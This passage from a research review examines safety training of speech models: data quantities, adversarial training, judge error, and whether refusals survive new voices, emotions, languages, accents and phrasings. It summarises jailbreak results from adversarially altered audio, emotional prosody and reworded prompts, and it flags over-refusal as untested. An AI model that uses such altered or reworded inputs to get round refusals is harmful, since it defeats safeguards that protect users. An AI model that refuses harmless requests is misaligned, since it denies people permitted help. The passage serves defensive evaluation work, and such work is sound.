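$$\frac{6{,}600}{166{,}600} \approx 4.0\% \text{ by count}, \qquad \frac{4}{154} \approx 2.6\% \text{ by time}$$

The two shares differ because the harmful recordings average 2.2 seconds, while the others average 3.4 seconds. A developer who plans by hours could therefore end up with 50% more refusals than expected.

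Alexos and colleagues used the harmful recordings in two ways. Plain safety tuning trains the model to refuse each one. Adversarial training first alters the recordings slightly to make the current model more likely to comply, then trains the model to refuse the altered versions. The alterations change as the model does, so they keep targeting its current weaknesses. The researchers alternated epochs (full passes over a dataset) of this safety training with epochs of harmless spoken questions, which keep the model helpful.

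On unaltered speech, the larger model's safety rate was 59.1% before safety training, 97.0% after plain tuning and 100% after adversarial training. The smaller model's rate rose from 48.4% to 85.3% with plain tuning and 90.7% with adversarial training. In the strongest test, in which someone with full access to the model alters the recordings, the larger model's rate was 12.1% without safety training, 48.5% after plain tuning and 71.2% after adversarial training.

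Training on four hours of harmful speech was enough to stop nearly all harmful answers to ordinary recordings, at least in the larger model, but it did not protect that model from deliberately altered ones. Adversarial training takes much more computation because it computes new alterations throughout the process.

The comparison between the two methods is flawed because plain tuning used the harmful recordings alone for 100 epochs, whereas adversarial training mixed in harmless questions. Some of the 22.7-point gain under the strongest test may therefore come from the harmless questions rather than the alterations.

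### Why the amount of harmless data matters

Alexos and colleagues repeated adversarial training with different amounts of harmless data, but they did not vary the number of harmful recordings. The table gives safety rates under the strongest test.

| Harmless examples | Harmful share by count | Larger model: safe | Smaller model: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 20.9% | 18.2% | 25.8% |
| 50,000 | 11.7% | 60.6% | 33.3% |
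| 160,000 | 4.0% | 71.2% | 19.7% |

The larger model became much safer as the share of harmful recordings in its training data fell. With 25,000 harmless examples, adversarial training left it far less safe than plain tuning did. A higher share of refusals therefore does not guarantee more robust refusals.

One reason may be that the extra questions improved the model's understanding of speech. The share of relevant answers rose from 77% to 86%. The model also trained for longer, since an epoch of 160,000 examples contains over six times as many updates as one of 25,000. The experiment can't separate the effects of the variety of the harmless data and the length of training.

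The smaller model did best with 50,000 examples, and Alexos and colleagues suggest that the full set made it overfit. They advise considering a model's size when choosing the mix. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* supports this advice for text models, reporting that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one. But the smaller speech model's drop from 33.3% to 19.7% amounts to nine test prompts, or 1.8 standard errors, so the evidence for overfitting is weak. The larger model's rise from 18.2% to 60.6% is more than five standard errors, which makes it much less likely to be due to chance.

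### What 66 test prompts can establish

All of these safety rates rest on 66 test prompts, so each prompt is worth 1.5 percentage points. The 97.0% for plain tuning is 64 safe answers out of 66. A Wilson interval, which Menezes and colleagues also use, gives the range of true rates that would fit such a result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

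Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 64/66$ and $n = 66$, the interval runs from 89.6% to 99.2%. The model might therefore answer anywhere from about one in 100 harmful requests to about one in ten. For 66 out of 66, the interval runs from 94.5% to 100%.

These intervals overlap, and comparing the two methods directly on unaltered speech is also inconclusive. The methods differed on only two prompts, both in favour of adversarial training. If the methods were equally good, both prompts would favour the same method half the time. The 15-prompt gap under the strongest test is about 2.7 standard errors and probably real.

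The automatic judge also introduces error. Four people labelled 100 answers, and the judge caught only 65% of the ones they considered unsafe. Under the strongest test, it flagged 34 of the larger model's answers as unsafe after plain tuning and 19 after adversarial training, which gives safety rates of 48.5% and 71.2%. If it missed 35% of unsafe answers in both cases and raised no false alarms, the true counts would be about 52 and 29, and the safety rates would be 21% and 56%.

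That correction can't be right for every model. For the model without safety training, it would raise the count from 58 to 89, but there were only 66 answers. The judge must either be more accurate on some models than others or sometimes flag safe answers. Adversarial training probably still does better, but the published rates are best treated as rough estimates.

The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, and the voices were synthetic, so high scores may overstate how well the models would do with real users.

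Alexos and colleagues also didn't test for over-refusal. This omission matters most for plain tuning, which trained the models only on refusals for 100 epochs. After such training, Xue and colleagues' text model refused every harmless request that resembled a harmful one, and the speech models may also refuse harmless requests.

The 160,000 other examples may also include some safety data, because the paper describes the text versions of its models as tuned for safety on the written part of that collection. If so, the speech models had seen more safety data than the 6,600 recordings. FLAN-T5 is also an old backbone that rarely refused anything to begin with, so a developer may need less data to restore refusals in a modern model.

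### Prompts, voices, share and passes

A figure like "6,600 harmful examples" doesn't reveal how many different requests the model learned from. If a developer records $P$ prompts in $V$ voices each and trains for $E$ epochs, the model sees

$$N = P \times V \times E$$

harmful examples, counting repeats. With $H$ harmless examples in each epoch, the harmful share is $PV/(PV + H)$. Two developers can have the same $N$ and the same share with very different numbers of prompts.

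Alexos and colleagues used between 2 and 26 voices for each prompt. At 2.2 seconds each, their 6,600 items are almost certainly individual recordings, so they probably contain between 250 and 3,300 different requests. Menezes and colleagues' text experiment also reused prompts, pairing 465 harmful prompts with 1,539 refusals, several for each.

Changing the loss weight also changes the influence of safety data without requiring more of it. In *Rebellion*, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio to reason before it answers, using 1,000 safety examples and 2,000 harmless ones, all voiced by TTS. The original model gave harmful answers to 12.31% of spoken AdvBench prompts. A weight of 0.1 on the safety examples and 0.9 on the harmless ones was enough to reduce this to zero.

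Prompts reworded to get past refusals were much harder for the model to refuse. The harmful-answer rate on them was 68.55% before training, 50.56% with a safety weight of 0.5 and 35.36% with 0.9. Huang and colleagues then kept the weight at 0.5 and the data unchanged, but disturbed the model's internal activations during training so that it had to refuse despite the disturbance. The rate fell to zero, and accuracy on mathematics and biology questions did not fall. They didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from excessive caution.

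The table compares the amounts of safety data in these speech experiments with Yang and colleagues' contrast pairs, which comprise 1,400 prompts, half of them harmful.

| Training | Harmful prompts | Voices per prompt | Harmful share by count | Epochs of harmful data | Harmful examples seen, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning, FLAN-T5 | about 250–3,300 | 2–26 | 100% | 100 | 660,000 |
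| Adversarial training, FLAN-T5 | about 250–3,300 | 2–26 | 4–21% | about 50 | 330,000 |
| Reasoning training, Qwen2-Audio | 1,000 | not reported | 33% | 16 | 16,000 |
| Contrast pairs, Qwen2-Audio | 700 | 1 | 50% | 10 | 7,000 |

The number of prompts varies far less than the number of examples seen. Both Qwen2-Audio experiments greatly reduced harmful answers to ordinary spoken requests with far less repetition than was used for FLAN-T5. The backbones and tests differ, so these results can't establish how many epochs are enough, but they suggest that a model which already refuses most harmful requests needs far fewer than 100.

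There may also be a minimum amount of data needed. Yang and colleagues' representation method worked with 700 pairs, but it failed when *SARSteer* retrained it with 100 samples. The two tests used different prompts and judges, though, so the failure may have had little to do with the amount of data.

Suppose a developer can make 2,000 recordings of harmful prompts. They could record 2,000 different prompts once each, spread across many voices, or 100 prompts in 20 voices each. At 2.2 seconds per recording, both sets last a little over an hour and take the same share of the batch. The text results support the first option, because gaps in coverage seem to cause more trouble than a shortage of repeats. To make these recordings 5% of the training examples, the developer would need 38,000 harmless ones, preferably including some that closely resemble the harmful prompts.

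## Whether refusals hold for new voices, languages and phrasings

Safety recordings made with TTS usually have clean audio, few voices and sentences phrased like written text. Users speak with traffic in the background, in many accents and moods, and seldom phrase a request the way they would type it. A model that refuses harmful prompts resembling its training recordings may still answer them in everyday use.

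Refusals may fail on new voices partly because the encoder's output depends on the voice and the room as well as the words. Training teaches the model to refuse when it receives vectors like those in the training set, and a shout or a strong accent may produce quite different ones. The model may also learn to refuse because of a feature that only the harmful recordings have. Alexos and colleagues used two public TTS systems, XTTS and Bark, for their harmful prompts and an in-house system for the harmless ones. Their harmful test prompts also came from XTTS and Bark, so a model could have scored well by refusing anything in those voices. Testing harmless prompts in the same voices would have revealed this, but they report no such test.

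Four kinds of change can separate a user's request from the training data, and a model that copes with one may fail on another:

- A new speaker says the same kind of sentence in the same language and a similar tone.
- A new manner of speaking keeps the words and the voice but changes the emotion, speed or loudness.
- A new accent changes how the words sound, and a new language also changes the words.
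- New wording asks for the same thing differently. Instead of "How do I forge a doctor's signature on a sick note?", someone might say "So, um, my boss wants a doctor's note and I never went, how would I fake one?"

### Voices in training and in testing

The table compares four methods for making speech models refuse. *SARSteer* computes a steering vector instead of training the model, but it has the same problem.

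| Study | Voices for harmful training prompts | Voices in the test | Source of test prompts | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues | One in-house TTS system | 15 people, all speakers of US English | A different collection | New speakers and new questions |
| Alexos and colleagues | XTTS and Bark, 2–26 voices per prompt | The same two systems | The same four collections | New questions of a familiar kind |
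| Yang and colleagues | Google TTS, a random US English voice per prompt | Those of an existing benchmark | A different collection | New questions |
| *SARSteer* | One OpenAI TTS system | The same system | The same collection | New questions of a familiar kind |

Only Peri and colleagues tested refusals on human voices. They did not also play the harmful questions in the training voice, so nobody knows how much the change of voice reduced safety. It can't have made much difference for their Flan-T5 model, which failed on only 2.5% of the human recordings, but it could account for much of Mistral's 18.6% failure rate. The 15 speakers read prepared questions, so the result is weak evidence about spontaneous speech.

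A test of new speakers needs many speakers more than it needs many recordings. If a model finds some voices harder than others, its answers to one voice will tend to resemble each other, and the recordings carry less information than their number suggests. A standard formula for the effective number of recordings is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of recordings, $m$ the number per speaker and $\rho$ the correlation between answers to the same speaker. If Peri and colleagues' 15 speakers shared the 180 questions equally, each read 12. With an invented correlation of 0.05, the 180 questions would be worth about 116 independent ones. If one person had read them all, they would be worth 18.

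Some evaluations use a single voice. In the main safety test by Aloufi and colleagues, one neutral female voice with an American accent speaks all 1,400 prompts. They used one voice so that differences between categories of harm would come from the words. But with the same invented correlation, for judging how a model treats speakers in general, the recordings would provide only about as much evidence as 20 independent ones. A developer can therefore infer almost nothing about other voices from Phi-4-Multimodal's safe responses to about 90% of the prompts.

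### The same words in six emotions

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* varies the emotion of spoken prompts while keeping the words and the speaker's voice the same. The researchers used CosyVoice 2, an open text-to-speech model, to voice the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. They made one neutral recording of each prompt and 15 emotional ones, covering five emotions at low, medium and high intensity, for a total of 8,320 recordings. They gave the model clips from CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech, as examples of how each emotion should sound. They remade any recording for which fewer than three trained annotators agreed on the emotion and its intensity.

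The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged harmful, averaged over the three intensities.

| Model | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.54 | 1.15 | 2.11 | 1.47 | 1.99 | 2.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.23 | 22.31 | 28.08 | 21.73 | 32.18 | 30.19 |
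| SALMONN 13B | 72.88 | 70.77 | 81.03 | 72.88 | 71.15 | 72.56 |
| Typhoon-audio | 64.04 | 71.79 | 67.76 | 67.50 | 68.85 | 69.29 |
| SpeechGPT | 17.50 | 12.82 | 14.87 | 14.36 | 14.48 | 16.35 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 3.27 | 8.01 | 5.58 | 4.62 | 4.68 | 3.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.73 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.63 | 3.14 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.08 | 2.76 | 4.81 | 2.89 | 3.98 | 2.82 |

The most dangerous emotion varied by model. Angry speech produced the highest rate of harmful answers in MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Typhoon-audio but the lowest, or joint lowest, in six of the other eight models. SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT gave harmful answers most often to neutral speech. For the models that already refused most prompts, the differences were small in absolute terms. MiniCPM-o-2.6 was the clearest exception, with harmful answers to 17 of 520 neutral recordings (3%) and about 125 of 1,560 angry ones (8%).

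For each model, the researchers then compared intensities for the non-neutral emotion with the highest rate:

| Model and emotion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, sad | 2.31 | 3.46 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, sad | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, fearful | 1.15 | 1.35 | 0.58 |
| SALMONN 7B, happy | 34.62 | 29.04 | 32.88 |
| SALMONN 13B, disgusted | 88.08 | 72.31 | 82.69 |
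| Typhoon-audio, angry | 70.96 | 74.23 | 70.19 |
| SpeechGPT, sad | 15.58 | 17.69 | 15.77 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, angry | 3.46 | 3.65 | 16.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, disgusted | 2.69 | 3.27 | 3.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, disgusted | 3.27 | 6.15 | 5.00 |

The paper concludes that medium emotional intensity is often the riskiest. This was true of five of the ten models, but the margins were small. Qwen2-Audio, for example, gave 18 harmful answers at medium intensity, 12 at low and 13 at high. The two largest differences don't fit the pattern. SALMONN 13B was safest at medium intensity, and MiniCPM-o-2.6 was much worse at high intensity than at the other two. A developer covering emotional speech should probably include all three levels.

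Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, found a far larger effect in Qwen2-Audio. With the words and the synthetic voice unchanged, the model gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 prompts in a neutral delivery and to between 28 and 38 in each of four other deliveries. Angry speech had the lowest rate of harmful answers for this model in the other study but the second highest here. The studies used different TTS systems and judges and partly different prompts, and their speech differed in pace. The other study's emotional recordings average 7.3 seconds for AdvBench prompts that average 12 words, or about 100 words a minute, while Qian and Li's neutral speech ran at 150 and their fastest at 235. Pace can't be the whole explanation, because one of Qian and Li's slower deliveries also drew many harmful answers. Whatever the cause, a model that seems stable when one TTS system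 expresses an emotion may not be stable when another does.

Evidence from human speech for the larger effect is limited. Qian and Li had three people each record 20 prompts with coached emotional delivery, and 25 of the 60 recordings got harmful answers. They don't give a matching rate for neutral human speech. Manner of speaking also affects needless refusals, though in *AOR-Bench* the direction of the effect differed between models.

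### Five languages and human voices

RedVox, the benchmark by Savoldi and colleagues, covers English, German, Spanish, Italian and French, and all its speech comes from human speakers. Participants adapted requests and stereotypes from two multilingual text collections. Each entry has a version that is part speech and part text, and a text-only version paired with an irrelevant recording of silence, ambient noise or babble. The released data contains 26 voices and 3,414 entries.

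Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models and had GPT-5.5 label the answers. The table gives the percentage labeled fully unsafe, excluding those labeled controversial.

| Model | English | German | Spanish | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime-2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
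| Gemma 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 | 13 | 19 | 12 | 15 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 12 | 15 | 26 | 17 | 16 |
| Voxtral | 14 | 24 | 28 | 26 | 28 |

On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of English entries and 10.0% of entries in other languages. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that developers have too little safety data in languages other than English. Testing a model's safety in a language doesn't close the gap by itself, since Microsoft tested Phi-4-Multimodal in eight languages, including Spanish.

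These rates are limited evidence about spoken refusals because only about a quarter of the entries contain speech. Most are written requests with an unrelated recording attached. The recording also affects the answers, and for Voxtral it raised the share of unsafe or controversial ones by up to 20 points over text alone. Speech was generally the worst condition, but the refusal gap between languages could still come largely from the backbone. In that case, written safety data in those languages might help as much as spoken data.

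The mix of entries also differs between languages, with stereotypes making up 37% of the Spanish set and 21% of the French one. Each set has only three speakers, and the 354 Spanish entries come from about 90 requests, each appearing in up to four forms. Qwen2-Audio's rise from 5% in English to 19% in Spanish is too large to be chance, but the differences of a few points in the safest models could easily be noise.

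None of the four methods in the earlier comparison was tested in a second language, so a developer who trains on English recordings has no direct evidence that the refusals will hold for Spanish recordings.

### Native and non-native accents

Savoldi and colleagues also compared 5 native and 13 non-native speakers of English, using their full, partly unreleased data. They ranked answers from best to worst as safe, safe only because the model misunderstood, controversial and unsafe. Their measure of the difference is

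$$r = P(\text{non-native gets the worse answer}) - P(\text{native gets the worse answer})$$

for a randomly chosen pair of answers, one to each kind of speaker. It is 0 if the model treats both groups alike and 1 if non-native speakers always fare worse. Six of the eight models showed a statistically significant disadvantage for non-native speakers, but in most it was negligible, with $r$ below 0.1. It was small for Gemma 4 and Voxtral and largest for gpt-realtime-2, at 0.346. That model mainly misunderstood non-native speakers more often and gave them harmless answers to the wrong question, which is a failure of service more than of safety.

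Results differed significantly between men's and women's voices for only two models. Phi-4-Multimodal did worse with women's voices, and gpt-realtime-2 did worse with men's. There were few speakers, and each apparently recorded different requests, so some of these differences may come from what people said rather than how they sounded.

Experiments with synthetic accents have found larger effects. The survey by Feng and colleagues describes one in which synthetic non-native accents led to more harmful answers than native ones. In a separate fairness test, Aloufi and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal 350 unsafe and 350 harmless prompts, each in 48 versions that varied the speaker's gender, accent and emotion. They compared the severity of safety failures when different groups said the same thing. Phi-4-Multimodal had smaller gaps overall, but its results differed between African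 accents and English or American ones. Qwen2-Audio's largest gap was between Indian accents and American or Australian ones, and its results also differed between sad speech and angry or happy speech.

Synthetic accents let researchers test exactly the same prompts in every accent, which RedVox did not do. But TTS may add distortions that no real speaker produces. RedVox's non-native speakers were researchers with proficient English, so its results may understate the problem for people with stronger accents. The two kinds of evidence don't really contradict each other, and neither comes from testing a model before and after training on spoken refusals.

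### Held-out prompts and new wording

Researchers normally test on prompts that the model has not trained on, but those prompts can still closely resemble the training data. *SARSteer*, for example, computes its steering vector from some question pairs and tests on the rest, which have the same source, TTS system and written instruction. If a model is trained on "How do I forge a prescription?" and tested on "How do I forge a passport?", it can pass by refusing every question that begins "How do I forge", yet it might still answer someone who asks what would make a home-made passport look real. Passing such a test shows that the model hasn't simply memorised its training examples, but not that it recognises the same request in other words.

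Peri and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used prompts from another collection, which make a better test. Yang and colleagues also varied the written part of the input during training, choosing at random from ten instructions such as "Follow the instruction in the audio." This should stop the model from tying its refusals to one instruction, though it doesn't vary the spoken question. The test questions in both studies were short and openly harmful, so they cover new topics better than new phrasings.

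Results are less encouraging for prompts deliberately reworded to get past refusals. Until Huang and colleagues also disturbed their model's activations during training, it gave harmful answers to more than 35% of these prompts. The rate is probably lower for ordinary users, who don't choose their words to defeat a model, but it may not be negligible. Bianchi and colleagues found that even phrasing a request as a question rather than an instruction affected how well text models refused.

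Conversational speech is the largest gap in the evidence. Liu and Liu tested models on requests with fillers and false starts, but they measured helpfulness. No published experiment seems to have trained a speech model on spoken refusals and then tested it on harmful requests in speakers' own words, or compared its responses to plainly worded harmful requests and innocent-sounding paraphrases of them.

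### More voices, noise and emotion in the training data

The usual remedy for narrow training data is augmentation, which means adding altered copies or new versions of the recordings. *Protect* (2025) describes this for a guard model, a separate filter that screens requests. Its developers turned written safety examples into speech at different speaking rates, in accents such as British and Indian English, and in styles such as that of a support agent. They added background noise to some of the recordings and discarded corrupted ones. They wanted the filter's labels to depend on what was said, regardless of how the speaker sounded. Because the filter only labels input, its results can't show how the same data would affect a speech model's own refusals.

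Nobody seems to have measured how augmenting spoken refusals affects speech models. Alexos and colleagues used up to 26 voices per prompt but did not train a version with fewer. Qian and Li recommend including varied delivery in safety training but did not try it. The paper on speaker emotion also leaves remedies to future work.

Peri and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on noise. Of two Flan-T5 models they tested, only one had first learned to transcribe human speech, some of it noisy. When they added random noise to the test recordings, that model lost up to 2.8% of its safe answers and the other lost at most 0.6%. Earlier training on noisy speech therefore gave no visible protection, although there was little loss to prevent in either model. SpeechGPT lost 20.3% of its safe answers with the louder noise and 22.2% with noise that was nearly inaudible. Since the quieter noise did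 at least as much damage, SpeechGPT may have been close to answering those questions even without noise.

Roh and colleagues mixed café noise into harmless recordings, which greatly reduced the damage from fine-tuning Kimi-Audio. They did not add noise to spoken refusals, so their result doesn't show that noisy refusals would be more robust.

Adding noise requires no new recordings, and adding TTS voices takes little work. Emotional speech takes more work because someone has to check that the TTS system produced the intended emotion. At least three annotators judged each of the 8,320 emotional and neutral recordings, for a total of about 25,000 judgements or more. New wording is harder to automate than new voices, but a developer could have a language model add hesitations, false starts and some background to each request before TTS reads it, then check that the request is still harmful.

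Harmless prompts need the same variety as harmful ones. If only the harmful recordings contain angry voices or street noise, the model can learn to refuse harmless requests that are spoken angrily or recorded near a road. A developer could avoid this by using the same voice, emotion and background noise for the harmful and harmless prompts in each contrast pair, so that only the words differ.
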